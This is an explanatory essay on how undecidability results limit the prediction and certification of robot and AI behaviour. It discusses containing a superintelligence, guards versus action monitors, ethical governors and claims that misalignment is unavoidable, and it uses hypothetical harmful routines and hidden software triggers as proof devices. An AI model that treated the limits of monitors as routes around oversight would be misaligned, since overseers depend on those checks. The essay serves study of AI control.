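# Undecidability and the limits of machine prediction: can a machine foresee what its decisions will meet?

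## What undecidability means and what a machine would have to foresee

The first of Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws of Robotics, from the stories in *I, Robot*, forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, to allow one to come to harm. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, points out that a robot under this law has to foresee harm. Because the law covers inaction, the robot must also predict what will happen if it does nothing. Engineers do not build Asimov's laws into real robots, but any machine that has to avoid harm must predict, at least roughly, what its actions will lead to.

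The theory of computation limits such prediction. Some yes-or-no questions have infinitely many cases, such as "does this program ever stop?", asked of every possible program. A question of this sort is undecidable if no single algorithm answers it correctly in every case. Several authors have concluded from undecidability results that a programmed agent, meaning a machine that uses an algorithm to compute its choices from its inputs and memory, can never foresee all the consequences of its actions. Whether that follows depends a good deal on what "foresee" means.

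Foreseeing everything involves three tasks, which a robot carrying medicines through a hospital can illustrate. The first is working out the consequences of an action in a fully known world. If the robot had a complete and correct description of the building, everyone's movements and its own software, working out whether an action ends in a collision would be a matter of calculation. The second is forecasting the next observation in an unknown world. In practice, the robot has a stream of sensor readings and must predict the next one from the earlier ones without knowing the rule that generates them. The third is listing in advance every kind of circumstance that could arise. The robot's designers have to decide what its software can represent, such as doors, beds, people and perhaps wet floors. If they miss a kind of circumstance that matters, neither calculation nor forecasting will account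 for it. A proof about one of these tasks need not apply to the others. The halting problem, the standard example of an undecidable question, concerns the first task, in which the robot lacks no information.

### Algorithms and Turing machines

An algorithm is a finite list of instructions so definite that a person or a machine can follow them without ingenuity. Alan Turing made the idea precise in 1936 with an imaginary device, now called a Turing machine. It has a tape of squares, as long as the calculation requires, and a head that reads and writes one symbol at a time. For each internal state and each symbol under the head, a finite table specifies the symbol to write, the direction to move and the next state. The machine halts when it reaches a state that calls for no further step.

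According to the Church–Turing thesis, a Turing machine can compute anything that any algorithm can compute. This is a thesis rather than a theorem because the everyday notion of an "algorithm" has no formal definition on which to base a proof. The evidence for it is still strong, because the logician Alonzo Church and others defined computation in quite different ways and all their definitions turned out to cover the same functions. In *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics*, a paper prompted by plans for autonomous weapons, Englert, Siebert and Ziegler (2014) add that every known digital computer is equivalent to a Turing machine in what it can compute, including networks of computers and standard quantum computers, which may be faster but can't solve any additional problems.

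A proof about Turing machines therefore applies to every programmed agent, whatever its hardware or programming language. Whether it also applies to people is a separate dispute, and Englert and colleagues explicitly make no claim about what a human in the robot's place could decide.

### The halting problem

The halting problem is the question of whether a given program, run on a given input, will ever stop. Someone waiting at a frozen screen faces a case of it. A program that prints one word and ends will halt, and one whose only instruction is to repeat that instruction will run forever, but most programs are harder to judge by eye. Turing's 1936 paper dealt with close relatives of this problem, such as whether a machine ever prints a given symbol. The name "halting problem" came later, with the logician Martin Davis, who was using it in lectures by 1952.

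A short proof that the halting problem is undecidable starts by assuming that a decider, D, exists. Given the text of any program P and any input x, D always finishes, and it outputs "yes" if P halts on x and "no" if P runs forever on x. A program's text is a string of symbols, so it can be used as input to another program, as it is when a compiler runs, or to the program itself.

Now use D to build a new program, G. Given the text of a program P, G does the following:

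1. It runs D on the pair (P, P), to find out whether P halts when its input is its own text.
2. If D outputs "yes", G enters an endless loop.
3. If D outputs "no", G stops.

If D exists, so does G, since G consists of D and a few extra lines. Suppose G runs on its own text. If G halts, then D, being correct, outputs "yes" for the pair (G, G), and G's second instruction makes it loop forever, so it does not halt. If G runs forever, then D outputs "no", and G's third instruction makes it stop. G must either halt or run forever, and both cases lead to a contradiction. The argument assumed only that D exists, so D does not exist.

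The argument applies to any program proposed as a decider. Englert and colleagues explain that each candidate must fail on some case in one of three ways: it predicts a halt for a program that runs forever, it predicts an endless run for a program that halts, or it gives no answer. They add that each candidate fails on infinitely many cases. If it failed on only finitely many, a programmer could in principle repair it with a table of the correct answers for those cases, and the repaired program would be a true decider, which cannot exist.

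Undecidable problems are also plentiful, which one can prove by counting. Every algorithm is a finite text, so all algorithms could be written in a single numbered list. There are too many sets of finite texts for any such list, and each set gives a yes-or-no problem ("does this text belong to the set?"). Most of these problems therefore have no algorithm. This alone is weak evidence of trouble for robots, since nearly all of these problems involve sets that nobody could describe or would care about. The halting problem matters more because it is explicit and programmers have practical reasons to want the answer.

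### What waiting can and cannot establish

One obvious method is to run P on x step by step with an interpreter. If P halts at step 4,000,000, the interpreter outputs "yes" after that step. If P never halts, the interpreter runs forever and outputs nothing. The halting problem is therefore semi-decidable, which means that an algorithm eventually confirms every "yes" but may run forever when the answer is "no".

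An interpreter can confirm that a program halts by running it, but no algorithm can confirm every case of a program running forever without also wrongly confirming some that halt. Suppose one could. We could alternate its steps with the interpreter's until one of them reported a result. One of them always would, so together they would decide whether any program halts, which no algorithm can do. Pérez-Acle compares this to watching a kettle, since waiting can confirm that it boils but not that it never will.

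A safety engineer wants assurance that a robot's program will never cause a collision. That claim resembles "this program runs forever", and no general method can confirm every true claim of that kind. The claim that the program will at some point cause a collision is more like "this program halts", because if it is true, a long enough run will reveal it.

### Reduction, with an example from number theory

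An argument that moves from halting to harm needs more than a resemblance between the two. In 1742 the mathematician Christian Goldbach conjectured, in effect, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, as 10 is 3 + 7 and 28 is 5 + 23. Pérez-Acle turns the conjecture into a small program, to be judged by a gatekeeper who reads the text of programs and must refuse any that would ever open a certain safe. The program goes through the even numbers 4, 6, 8 and so on, checking whether each is the sum of two primes. Each check takes finite time because only finitely many primes are smaller than the number. If the program finds an even number that is not such a sum, it opens the safe.

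The program is easy to read, and it opens the safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is false. Computers have checked the even numbers up to 4 × 10¹⁸ without finding an exception, so the program will pass any test run of practical length. In 1973 Chen Jingrun came close to a proof by showing that every sufficiently large even number is the sum of a prime and a number with at most two prime factors. But the conjecture was still open in October 2026, when *Fourth moments of prime exponential sums and exceptional sets* appeared. To certify that the program will never open the safe, the gatekeeper would have to prove the conjecture, which number theorists have failed to do for more than 280 years.

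The example translates a question about prime numbers into a question about what a program will do. A reduction is a computable translation that does this for every case of a question. For any program P and input x, a computer can mechanically write a new program that first simulates P on x, with no outward effect, and then opens the safe if the simulation halts. The new program opens the safe exactly when P halts on x. An algorithm that could tell, for every program, whether it ever opens the safe would therefore also decide the halting problem, which is undecidable, so no such algorithm exists.

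The direction of the translation is easy to get wrong. Translating halting into safe-opening shows that predicting the safe is at least as hard as predicting halts. The reverse translation would show only that predicting the safe is no harder than predicting halts, which would not prove it undecidable. The Goldbach program doesn't prove undecidability by itself either, because it is a single case. The proof requires the whole family of programs, one for each P and x.

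### Rice's theorem

The reduction does not depend on safes. In 1953, Henry Gordon Rice published the general result that every non-trivial semantic property of programs is undecidable. A semantic property concerns what a program does, not how its text is written, so if two programs give the same results on the same inputs, either both have the property or neither does. "Non-trivial" means only that some programs have the property and others lack it. "Answers 0 whenever the input is 5" and "gives an answer on every input" are both non-trivial semantic properties.

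The proof uses the same method. Let Z be a program that runs forever on every input, and assume that Z lacks the property. (If Z has it, the same argument works for the opposite property, since an algorithm that decides one decides the other.) Choose a program Q that has the property. For any P and x, build a program that runs P on x, discards the result, and then behaves like Q. If P halts on x, the new program gives the same results as Q, so it has the property. If P runs forever on x, the new program runs forever on every input, as Z does, so it lacks the property. An algorithm that detected the property would therefore decide halting. Pérez-Acle proves a closely related theorem for rules about a program's visible actions, which are closer to what a robot does than returning answers is.

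Rice's definition of a semantic property excludes properties of a program's text. "Has fewer than a thousand lines" is one such property, and one can decide it by counting. "Contains no loops, jumps or calls to itself" is another, and any program that has it will halt. Englert and colleagues mention textual criteria like these, and stress that any collection of them will miss or misjudge some programs. The definition also excludes "stops within 100 steps on input 5". This property describes a run, but it isn't semantic because two programs with the same results can differ in speed. One can decide it by running the program on input 5 for 100 steps.

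### Undecidable, uncertain, chaotic and slow

Prediction can fail for reasons other than undecidability. Englert and colleagues distinguish some of them using variants of the trolley problem, the thought experiment about a runaway railway car. In one variant, a bystander with a gun sees a villain trying to throw a railway switch to send the car towards some workers. The bystander does not know that rust has jammed the switch, so shooting the villain would injure him needlessly. In another, the villain is about to repent, but the bystander cannot know this. Both bystanders face uncertainty, because a fact is missing or the future is not yet fixed, and better reasoning would not help them.

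The final variant removes the uncertainty. The villain is now an engineer who has written the software that will control the switch and hands over the complete source code. A robot must detain the engineer if the software would ever send a car onto a track where people are working, and release the engineer otherwise. Because the software is deterministic and the robot can read every line, the robot already has all the information that determines the right decision. Even so, no algorithm reaches the right decision for every program such an engineer might write.

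A chaotic system, such as the weather, magnifies small errors in the measurement of its starting state, so forecasts of it fail because the measurements are imprecise, not because there is no algorithm. Other questions are merely slow to compute. A program could in principle determine whether White can force a win in chess by searching every line of play, but no computer could finish the search. The halting question is also of this kind when the machine has a fixed, finite memory, because such a machine must eventually either stop or repeat an earlier state.

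Logicians also use "undecidable" in another sense, for a single statement that a given system of axioms can neither prove nor refute. The continuum hypothesis, a statement about the sizes of infinite sets, is undecidable in this sense under the usual axioms of set theory. In the theory of computation, the word applies only to a question with infinitely many cases, not to any one of them.

### What the theorems leave open

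It follows that no single program is "undecidable". The Goldbach program either opens the safe one day or never does. If we write two one-line programs, one that prints "yes" and one that prints "no", one of them already gives the right answer, although nobody can yet say for certain which. If a mathematician proves the conjecture, the gatekeeper can pass the program. An outsider can predict even the contrary program G by running a real but imperfect candidate for D on the pair (G, G). If the candidate answers, G will do the opposite.

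However, any one method has a limit. If a system of axioms proves only truths and a computer can check its proofs, then some programs run forever without the system containing a proof that they do. Otherwise, a search through all its proofs would confirm every endless run, which is impossible. A stronger system may settle cases that the first one misses, but it will miss others. The theorems rule out a single method that settles every case, but they do not identify a case that no method can settle.

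Undecidability is a worst-case result, so the theorems also don't show how common the hard cases are. Pérez-Acle is explicit that they neither show that agents now in use fail nor give any probability of harm. Automatic tools such as the T2 prover have established that certain routines in Windows device drivers always finish. The undecidability of halting doesn't prevent this, because T2 doesn't have to handle every possible program. Programmers of systems with strict deadlines write in restricted styles that make such proofs easy. A robot's designers can do the same, since they choose which program to write, but the gatekeeper and the robot at the railway switch must judge whatever program someone else gives them.

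## Proofs about robots and their programs

Englert and colleagues built a series of four cases from the trolley problem, including the one where the robot at the railway switch has to judge an engineer by reading the engineer's software. In the first case, a plain dilemma, a runaway car is heading for a group of children, and the only way to save them is to send it down a track where men are working. Someone gets hurt either way, so an agent that fails to find the right choice has not overlooked anything.

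The remaining cases all have a right choice. When the villain is about to repent, the robot can't identify that choice because the future is open. When rust has jammed the switch, the robot lacks a necessary fact. Englert and colleagues point out that a person would do no better than a robot in any of the first three cases. In the engineer's case, the robot has all the information, and undecidability is the only obstacle.

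The robot may hold the engineer for any length of time. Even with unlimited time, no method can confirm every harmless program as harmless, so a robot that never releases a guilty engineer by mistake will hold some innocent ones forever.

Englert and colleagues also give a military version, in which terrorists have tampered with the software of some self-driving convoys. Drones land on suspicious vehicles and read the autopilot's program. A drone must use deadly force if and only if the program is malicious. The scenario is artificial, but people do have to inspect software for hidden triggers, such as the one in the Michelangelo virus, which activated only on a particular calendar date.

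### Programs that always stop

Proposition 10 of Englert and colleagues shows that the halting problem remains an obstacle even when the software always finishes, and quickly. Much control software does work in short bursts, reading its inputs, setting the switch and ending.

The proposition concerns a program A, one marked instruction in A, and a whole number c. On every input of n binary digits, A stops within c·n + c steps, so it runs in linear time. The question is whether any input leads A to execute the marked instruction, which in the railway example would send a car towards the workers. This question is undecidable, even when A is guaranteed to meet the time limit.

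The proof is a reduction from the halting problem. For any program B and any input y, a computer can mechanically write a program A that treats its own input z, of length n, as follows:

1. It simulates the first n steps of B on y. The digits of z play no part, and only their number matters.
2. If B halts within those n steps, A executes the marked instruction and stops.
3. If B is still running, A stops at a different instruction.

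If A counts the steps efficiently, the simulation takes time proportional to n, so A stays within its time limit. Suppose B halts on y after 4,000 steps. Then every input of 4,000 digits or more leads A to the marked instruction. If B never halts on y, no input leads A there. An algorithm that answered the question about A would therefore decide whether B halts on y.

Any single run of A is easy to predict, because one can run it and wait for it to end. The difficulty is in predicting what A will do on every possible input. An inspector who tries every input of up to 3,999 digits finds nothing wrong, but this doesn't show what A will do with 4,000 digits. For a robot that reads a stream of sensor signals, the input grows as the robot operates, so a trigger of this kind could be a date or a number of hours in service.

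### From halting to harm

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, apply the same method to a superintelligence, a hypothetical machine far more intelligent than the most gifted people. They treat it as a machine running a program R that takes the state of the world, D, as input. To contain it, a controller would need a procedure Harm(R, D) that always finishes and correctly determines whether running R on D will harm people. The controller would block the run if it would cause harm and allow it otherwise.

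The proof that no such procedure exists uses the same reduction as for the safe, with harm in place of the safe's opening. A program called HaltHarm runs a Turing machine T on an input I, isolated from the outside world. If T halts, HaltHarm then calls a routine, HarmHumans, that harms people within a finite time. HaltHarm therefore harms people exactly when T halts on I.

The proof does not depend on a definition of harm, so disputes about what counts as harm don't affect the result. HarmHumans could be any routine with a visible effect. This makes the result very general, but it also means the result isn't specific to harm. Whether an arbitrary program will sound a horn is undecidable for the same reason, yet engineers can still build a machine that never sounds one.

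Alfonseca and colleagues get from this theorem to the claim in their title by assuming that the superintelligence can simulate every Turing machine, that its input can include anything such a machine could run on, and that its language contains at least one harmful operation. Under this assumption, the question stays undecidable across all possible inputs even though R is a single fixed machine. If a robot runs any program that its users or surroundings supply, and can do harm afterwards, keeping the robot's own software unchanged does not make the question decidable. But a robot that carries medicines need not accept programs from strangers. Similarly, an office computer can run any program, but while it is running only a calculator, it does only what the calculator does.

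Alfonseca and colleagues reply, in effect, that a superintelligence could not be so limited. They argue that formal verification, the mathematical proof that a program meets its specification, works only for restricted classes of programs, and that a machine meant to help with epidemics, poverty or climate change must be written in a language that can express any computation. But a programmer can write very predictable programs in such a language, like the device-driver routines that the T2 prover has shown to finish. The theorem does not answer whether a useful superintelligence could be equally predictable, which is an open engineering question.

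Alfonseca and colleagues also compare the problem with that of busy beavers. Among the Turing machines with a given number of states that halt when started on a blank tape, a busy beaver is one that leaves the most symbols behind. In 2021, they cited about 40 five-state machines that nobody had proved would halt or run forever, and considered it reasonable to assume that checking a vastly larger program for harm would be harder still. But a program's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to analyze. A million-line program in which every loop has a fixed limit is certain to halt, while experts can spend decades failing to settle whether a five-state machine does. Although the halting problem remains undecidable in general, an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled all the remaining five-state machines in 2024 with a computer-checked proof.

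### Rice's theorem for robots that never stop

Rice's theorem, which shows that every non-trivial semantic property of ordinary programs is undecidable, does not carry over directly to robots. Van Leeuwen and Wiedermann (2021) explain why in *Impossibility Results for the Online Verification of Ethical and Legal Behaviour*. A robot's program keeps taking in new signals and always responds to them in finite time. The proof of Rice's theorem relies on programs that may compute forever without giving an answer, and such programs would not count as robot programs.

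*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) avoids this problem by treating the record of an agent's whole interaction as the output of one computation. If the interaction never ends, the computation has no output. Agents are then ordinary programs, so Rice's theorem applies to them directly. This works for interactions that are supposed to end, but not for a robot that responds on time forever. Wiedermann and van Leeuwen prove a separate theorem for such robots in *Validating Non-trivial Semantic Properties of Autonomous Robots* (2022).

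Their robot repeats a cycle in which it reads a situation s from its sensors and issues a response b, using at most a fixed number of instructions. A run is the endless stream of these pairs, (s₀, b₀), (s₁, b₁) and so on. The same robot produces different runs in different surroundings, and its behaviour is the set of all the runs it could produce. A property is also a set of runs, those that comply with some rule. A robot has the property only if every run it could produce is in that set.

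The theorem applies to properties that are non-trivial, in the same sense as in Rice's theorem, and regular. "Regular" involves idling, which is what a robot does when it issues only blank responses. A property is regular if it meets two conditions:

- A run that breaks the rule still breaks it if we put any finite period of idling in front.
- A run of pure idling that breaks the rule still breaks it if we put any finite period of activity in front.

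"Never hit a person" meets both conditions, because a collision breaks the rule whatever came before it. "Wait ten seconds before moving off" fails the condition about added idling, because the idling can turn a violation into compliance. "Deliver at least one box of medicine" fails the condition about added activity, since the robot could make its delivery during that activity and then idle forever.

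The proof depends on idle robots, which issue only blank responses but can compute internally. All idle robots look the same from outside, so either all of them comply with a given rule or none do. The halting proof showed by contradiction that no algorithm can decide, for every program P, whether P halts when run on its own text.

Suppose that idling complies with the rule, as it would with most prohibitions, and that some robot N breaks the rule. We can then build a new robot that idles while it simulates P internally, a few steps per cycle, and starts to behave like N if the simulation halts. If P runs forever, the new robot idles forever and complies. If P halts, the new robot breaks the rule as N does, because the property is regular and so the earlier idling makes no difference.

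Suppose instead that idling breaks the rule, as it might if the robot has a duty to help patients who fall. Let M be a robot that complies. We build a new robot that behaves like M while simulating P in the background, and that idles forever if the simulation halts. If P runs forever, the new robot always behaves like M and so complies. If P halts, the robot stops helping, and by regularity it breaks the rule despite its earlier work.

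Either way, the new robot complies exactly when P never halts, so no algorithm can tell from a robot's program whether it will always comply. Nor can any algorithm eventually confirm every compliant robot, because none can eventually confirm every program that never halts. The robot responds on time in every cycle because it simulates only a few steps of P per cycle. To simulate P, it needs unlimited memory or a connection to a computer that has it.

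This construction uses the same basic method as the proofs about the switch and HaltHarm. Each embeds an arbitrary program in an otherwise understandable machine and makes a visible event depend on whether that program halts. Wiedermann and van Leeuwen make their result more general by assuming very little about the rule. They regard ethical and legal conduct as clearly non-trivial and regular, and give driving by the traffic rules as an example of a non-trivial property.

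Regularity is less obvious for some duties than they suggest. Suppose a patient is lying on the floor and the robot must call a nurse. A robot that idles from the start breaks the rule, but one that calls and then idles does not, so earlier activity can turn a violation into compliance. Pérez-Acle gives a different proof of undecidability for a duty of this sort. For the rule that every request must eventually receive an answer, no method can confirm all the programs that comply, and none can confirm all those that fail, because an answer that has not come yet may still come. Asimov's clause about inaction imposes duties to act, which makes it harder to certify than a plain prohibition.

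Wiedermann and van Leeuwen also prove that interactive testing cannot give a correct verdict on every robot. In this kind of testing, a tester reads a robot's program and steers the robot through chosen situations for a finite time.

### Judging a program and stopping an action

Wiedermann and van Leeuwen conclude from these results that there can be no general "ethical governor", a proposed component that would keep a robot from acting unethically while it operates. For some rules, this conclusion is too strong. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) distinguishes a guard, which examines a program or a text before anyone uses it, from a monitor, which checks each action just before it takes effect and can stop the program. If the rule is a list of forbidden actions, a monitor can enforce it without error on any program, because it can recognise a forbidden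 action when it comes up without having to predict whether one will.

A monitor on the medicine robot could refuse every command to unlock the drug drawer outside a ward, whatever the rest of the software did. To enforce "Do not harm anyone", however, the monitor would have to predict what happens next, because that determines whether a command such as "drive forward" harms someone. The theorems are therefore a bigger obstacle to enforcing rules about distant consequences than to enforcing rules about particular commands.

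Amer and colleagues also prove a theorem about guards on language models. If a model can produce any text, a guard can block every forbidden text and pass every permitted one only if an algorithm can decide which texts are forbidden. When the rule is undecidable, meaning no algorithm can do this, a guard that blocks every forbidden text must also block infinitely many permitted ones. They add that this result doesn't set a minimum for the average error rate.

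That corrects Alfonseca and colleagues, who write that in judging whether machines are harmful, we can at best make the error rate as small as we like, but not zero. The theorem does not establish that the rate must stay above zero in practice, because a procedure may fail on infinitely many programs and still be right about every program that anyone ever runs. Englert and colleagues are more careful. They say that the hard cases might or might not be rare, and that even the meaning of "most programs" is unclear, because the proportions depend on how programs are written down.

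Pérez-Acle shows that any set of approval rules that never approves an unsafe program also fails to approve some safe program hardly longer than the rules themselves. But someone would have to write that program with the rules in view, as an adversary might. A company that wants approval for its hospital robot will avoid writing such a program if it can.

All of these proofs assume that a checker must judge arbitrary programs, which is where they differ most from ordinary engineering. In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) accept that no algorithm can tell whether an arbitrary AI model meets a non-trivial standard of conduct. But they point out that people can build an unlimited number of systems that provably meet it by combining operations already proven to meet it. Van Leeuwen and Wiedermann make a similar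 concession when they recommend limiting which programs robots may run. The assumption of arbitrary programs suits the drones that inspect convoys much better than a manufacturer checking its own product.

### Autonomous weapons and the duty to supply proofs

Englert and colleagues say their results make a strong case for banning autonomous weapons. Their reasoning is as much political as mathematical. When an autonomous weapon kills unlawfully, it may be unclear whether the producer or the owner is liable, and the researchers expect some governments to find that convenient. A government could even cite the halting problem and call the killing a regrettable exception that nobody could have avoided.

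The theorem itself does little to support the ban. It shows that an autonomous weapon must choose wrongly in some conceivable case, but human soldiers also choose wrongly, and the proof does not compare the two. The worry about excuses is more substantial, and it remains a reason for caution even though the excuse is a bad one. No theorem makes an error in a particular case unavoidable, since no single program is undecidable. Amer and colleagues argue more broadly that the impossibility of a perfect general safeguard does not relieve anyone of responsibility for the system they build or use.

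Their other main proposal follows more directly from the mathematics. They want the producer of an intelligent machine to submit a specification, the software, and a proof that the software meets the specification before an authority approves the machine. The proof would have to be in a form that a program such as Coq or Isabelle can check. Undecidability doesn't prevent this, because checking a finished proof is a finite, mechanical task, even though no algorithm can find a proof for every correct program. The requirement also makes the producer responsible for the proof, and the producer can choose a program that is easy to prove correct.

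The drawback is that the authority will turn away some harmless programs for which nobody has found a proof. The engineer at the switch would remain in custody until someone found a proof, but could rewrite the software to make one easier to find. A proof shows only that the software meets its specification. If the specification describes a lawful target wrongly, software that meets it can still attack the wrong people. Englert and colleagues also want machines to keep tamper-proof logs, like an aircraft's flight recorder, so that investigators can reconstruct what went wrong.

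### Whether a machine can be a moral agent

Passamonti's *Why Machines Can't Be Moral* (2024) makes the more sweeping claim that machines cannot be moral agents if they derive their moral principles from the bottom up instead of being given rules. Passamonti argues that, because of the halting problem, such a machine may never finish reasoning about a moral question. The main example is a military drone whose target has surrounded himself with human shields. The drone might compute forever without reaching a decision, whereas a human operator, Passamonti asserts, would always decide.

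The halting problem does not have this consequence, because its undecidability does not make any particular program run forever. The drone will always decide if its designer gives it a timer and a default action, such as holding fire when time runs out. Melo and colleagues propose such a constraint to guarantee that an AI model always reaches an end state in finite time. Wiedermann and van Leeuwen's robots also respond in every cycle, but the theorem about them still applies because it concerns whether an outsider can certify a robot's conduct, not whether the robot can reach a decision.

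Always reaching a decision is also a low standard for moral agency, since a machine that tosses a coin meets it. The argument favours the human operator only if the operator always decides correctly, which Passamonti does not show. Passamonti also concedes that some moral decisions are computable, so the remaining claim is that a machine will sometimes fail to work out the right answer. That would disqualify machines but not people only if people never failed in the same way.

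### Whether misalignment is unavoidable

In AI research, "alignment" means getting a system to act in keeping with human values and interests. Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2026), in *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution*, conclude that perfect alignment is mathematically impossible for sufficiently general systems. Their proof, in the paper's supplement, describes an AI agent that simulates an arbitrary Turing machine. If the Turing machine halts, the agent's outputs settle to a constant value, and otherwise they keep changing. An algorithm that could determine, for every agent, whether its outputs will settle would therefore decide the halting problem.

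The supplement extends the conclusion to any agent based on a large language model, and adds that steering such an agent must be impossible for the same reason. Neither step follows. The reduction shows that no single method predicts the behaviour of every agent someone might build, including agents built to imitate Turing machines, but it doesn't show that a given agent is unpredictable. For example, an agent that returns the same sentence to every question has obviously settled. Nor would unpredictability rule out steering, because a monitor can stop a forbidden action without predicting it.

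Convergence is also different from alignment, since an agent's outputs could settle on a harmful answer or vary endlessly among harmless ones. A perfect test for convergence would therefore not be a test for alignment, and the lack of a perfect convergence test does not make misalignment inevitable. A weaker claim does hold: no algorithm can inspect every possible agent and sort the aligned from the misaligned without error.

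As a remedy, Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues propose "managed misalignment", in which AI agents with different aims keep one another in check so that none becomes dominant. They ran ten ethical debates among commercial language models, with a human expert as provocateur, and among open models, with two of the models as provocateurs. In the 1,029 comments they analysed, the open models changed their positions more often and expressed more varied ideas. The team interprets this variety as a source of resilience. But they measured opinions and tone, and did not show one agent preventing another from doing harm. In the supplement, they also argue that the chance of all the agents turning harmful falls exponentially as their number grows. This assumes that the agents' objectives are unrelated, which the debates do not establish.

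### Whether people face the same limit

Englert and colleagues leave open whether a person who checked the engineer's code by hand could always make the right choice. A person who follows a fixed procedure is carrying out an algorithm, which will fail on some programs just as the robot's does. To be right about every program, a person would need an ability that no algorithm can reproduce.

Alfonseca and colleagues quote Turing's remark that a man with paper, pencil and rubber who keeps to strict discipline is in effect a universal machine. This shows that people can carry out any computation a Turing machine can, given enough time and paper. To extend the limit to people, one would also have to prove that they can do nothing more, which the remark does not show. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025) likewise describes AI systems as limited "in ways similar to humans", because there are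 truths they will never be able to prove. The comparison with people is only a comment on the paper's theorems, which are about AI systems.

Some philosophers have argued that the limit does not apply to people. In 1961 J. R. Lucas used Gödel's incompleteness theorem to argue that, for any machine supposed to be equivalent to a human mind, a person can recognise as true a statement that the machine cannot prove. The standard reply is that the statement is guaranteed to be true only if the machine's reasoning is consistent, and that a person may be unable to know whether a machine as complicated as a mind is consistent. The dispute continues, and theorems about Turing machines cannot settle it, because it is about whether Turing machines adequately describe people.

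Mathematicians sometimes settle a case by inventing a new method, as they did with the last five-state machines. But they could settle many cases, even very hard ones, and still fail on others forever, so this record does not show that people are exempt. It also gives a human inspector no advantage at the moment of decision. If the engineer's software searched for an exception to Goldbach's conjecture and threw the switch on finding one, a human guard who insisted on certainty would have to keep the engineer in custody, just as the robot would.

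## Proofs about forecasting the next observation

The checkers in the previous section could read the complete program they judged. A robot in a hospital corridor has no program describing the world around it, so it must forecast its next sensor reading from earlier ones.

Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, studies this task in a very simple form. The observations are bits that arrive one at a time. For example, each bit might record whether a door was open (1) or closed (0) at a given second. A computable predictor is a program that takes any finite string of bits, including the empty one, and always stops and outputs one bit, its forecast of the next. It learns to predict a sequence if, from some point on, all its forecasts are right, even if nobody can tell when that point has come.

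Legg gives the predictor unlimited time, memory and data, and asks it to learn only computable sequences, meaning infinite sequences that some program writes out bit by bit. A failure therefore can't be due to a slow processor or too little data.

### A sequence that defeats each predictor

Legg's Lemma 3.3 shows that for every computable predictor there is a computable sequence on which all its forecasts are wrong. The first bit of the sequence is the opposite of the predictor's forecast from the empty string, and each later bit is the opposite of its forecast from the bits so far. The sequence is computable because the predictor always halts. The construction resembles the self-opposing program in the halting proof, but it leads to no contradiction, because the predictor can exist and still be wrong about every bit.

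One simple predictor repeats the last bit and forecasts 0 on the empty string. The first bit of the opposing sequence is therefore 1. The predictor then forecasts 1, so the second bit is 0, and the sequence continues 1, 0, 1, 0 forever. The pattern is simple, but the predictor gets every bit wrong. A predictor that instead repeats the bit from two places back, with 0 as its first two forecasts, makes only one mistake on this sequence, but it gets every bit of 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0 wrong.

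The opposing sequence is also about as simple as the predictor. The Kolmogorov complexity of a sequence is the length in bits of the shortest program that writes it out, and a predictor's is the length of the shortest program that makes the same forecasts. Changing the programming language changes these lengths by at most a fixed amount. A program for the opposing sequence needs only the predictor's program and a few extra lines that run it and flip its forecasts, so the sequence's complexity exceeds the predictor's by at most a constant.

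Every predictor fails on some sequence, but no computable sequence makes every predictor fail, because anyone who has the sequence's program can write a predictor that runs it and reads off the next bit. The difficulty is that the designer must choose the predictor before knowing the sequence.

Adding randomness to the predictor does not remove the problem. As Legg explains, a program can simulate a randomised predictor closely enough to estimate how likely each forecast is, and then continue the sequence with the less likely bit. The predictor will be right about half the time at best, which is better than being wrong every time but no better than tossing a coin.

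Forecasting probabilities instead of bits doesn't help either. A program can generate a sequence in which the forecaster gave each actual bit a probability of at most one half, so the forecasts never approach certainty about the correct bits. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, traces this version of the argument to the philosopher Hilary Putnam, who used it in 1963 against Rudolf Carnap's attempt to build a logic of induction.

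### How complex a good predictor must be

Legg's Theorem 4.3 shows that no short predictor can learn every reasonably simple sequence. Every predictor fails to learn some sequence whose complexity is at most the predictor's own plus a constant. If a predictor learns every sequence of complexity up to n, the sequence it fails to learn must have complexity above n. The predictor's own complexity must therefore be at least n minus a constant.

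A matching positive result shows that a predictor whose complexity is only slightly above n is enough. Some programs of length up to n write an infinite sequence, and the rest stall at some point. Let h be the number that never stall. After seeing k bits, the predictor runs all the programs of length up to n in parallel until h of them have written k + 1 bits. It then copies the next bit from one whose output agrees with the record so far. When the record is long enough, only the h programs that never stall write k + 1 bits, and only the true sequence still agrees with the record. Apart from some fixed instructions, the predictor has to store only h, which takes little more than n bits.

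But no algorithm can compute h from n. If one could, the predictor would need to store only n, which takes about log n bits, and Theorem 4.3 rules out a predictor that short. Legg's proof therefore shows that powerful predictors exist but doesn't give a way to find them. Another of Legg's theorems shows that any consistent system of axioms has a limit on n, above which it can't prove that any particular predictor learns every sequence of complexity up to n. Legg puts this limit at around n = 1,000 for reasonable choices of axioms and programming language, and expects that developing very general predictors will become mainly a matter of experiment.

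So a manufacturer could not prove that a robot's forecasting software learns everything up to a high level of complexity. But few robots need such software. A predictor can learn some sequences far more complex than itself. For example, one that always forecasts 0 will learn any sequence that ends in an endless run of 0s, however long and disordered its beginning. Legg also applies the theorems to agents that learn from rewards, because such an agent has to forecast which actions will bring a reward. But it may not have to forecast much else. A robot that stops before every door can avoid being hit by a door without forecasting when it will open.

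### Solomonoff's universal predictor

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff described a forecasting method that learns every computable sequence. It treats every program as a hypothesis about what generates the observations, and gives shorter programs more weight. In the version that *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) presents, hypothesis number i starts with the weight 2^(−K(i)), where K(i) is the Kolmogorov complexity of i. After each observation, the forecaster multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability the hypothesis assigned to that observation. The next forecast is the weighted average of all the hypotheses' predictions. If the observations come from any computable process, including a random one, the forecasts converge on the true probabilities.

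Suppose that a hypothesis with a starting weight of 2⁻⁵⁰⁰ predicts every bit correctly. The weighted average then gives the whole record a probability of at least 2⁻⁵⁰⁰, however long the robot runs. Each time the forecaster gives a probability of one half or less to the bit that comes next, the probability of the record falls by at least half, so this can happen at most 500 times.

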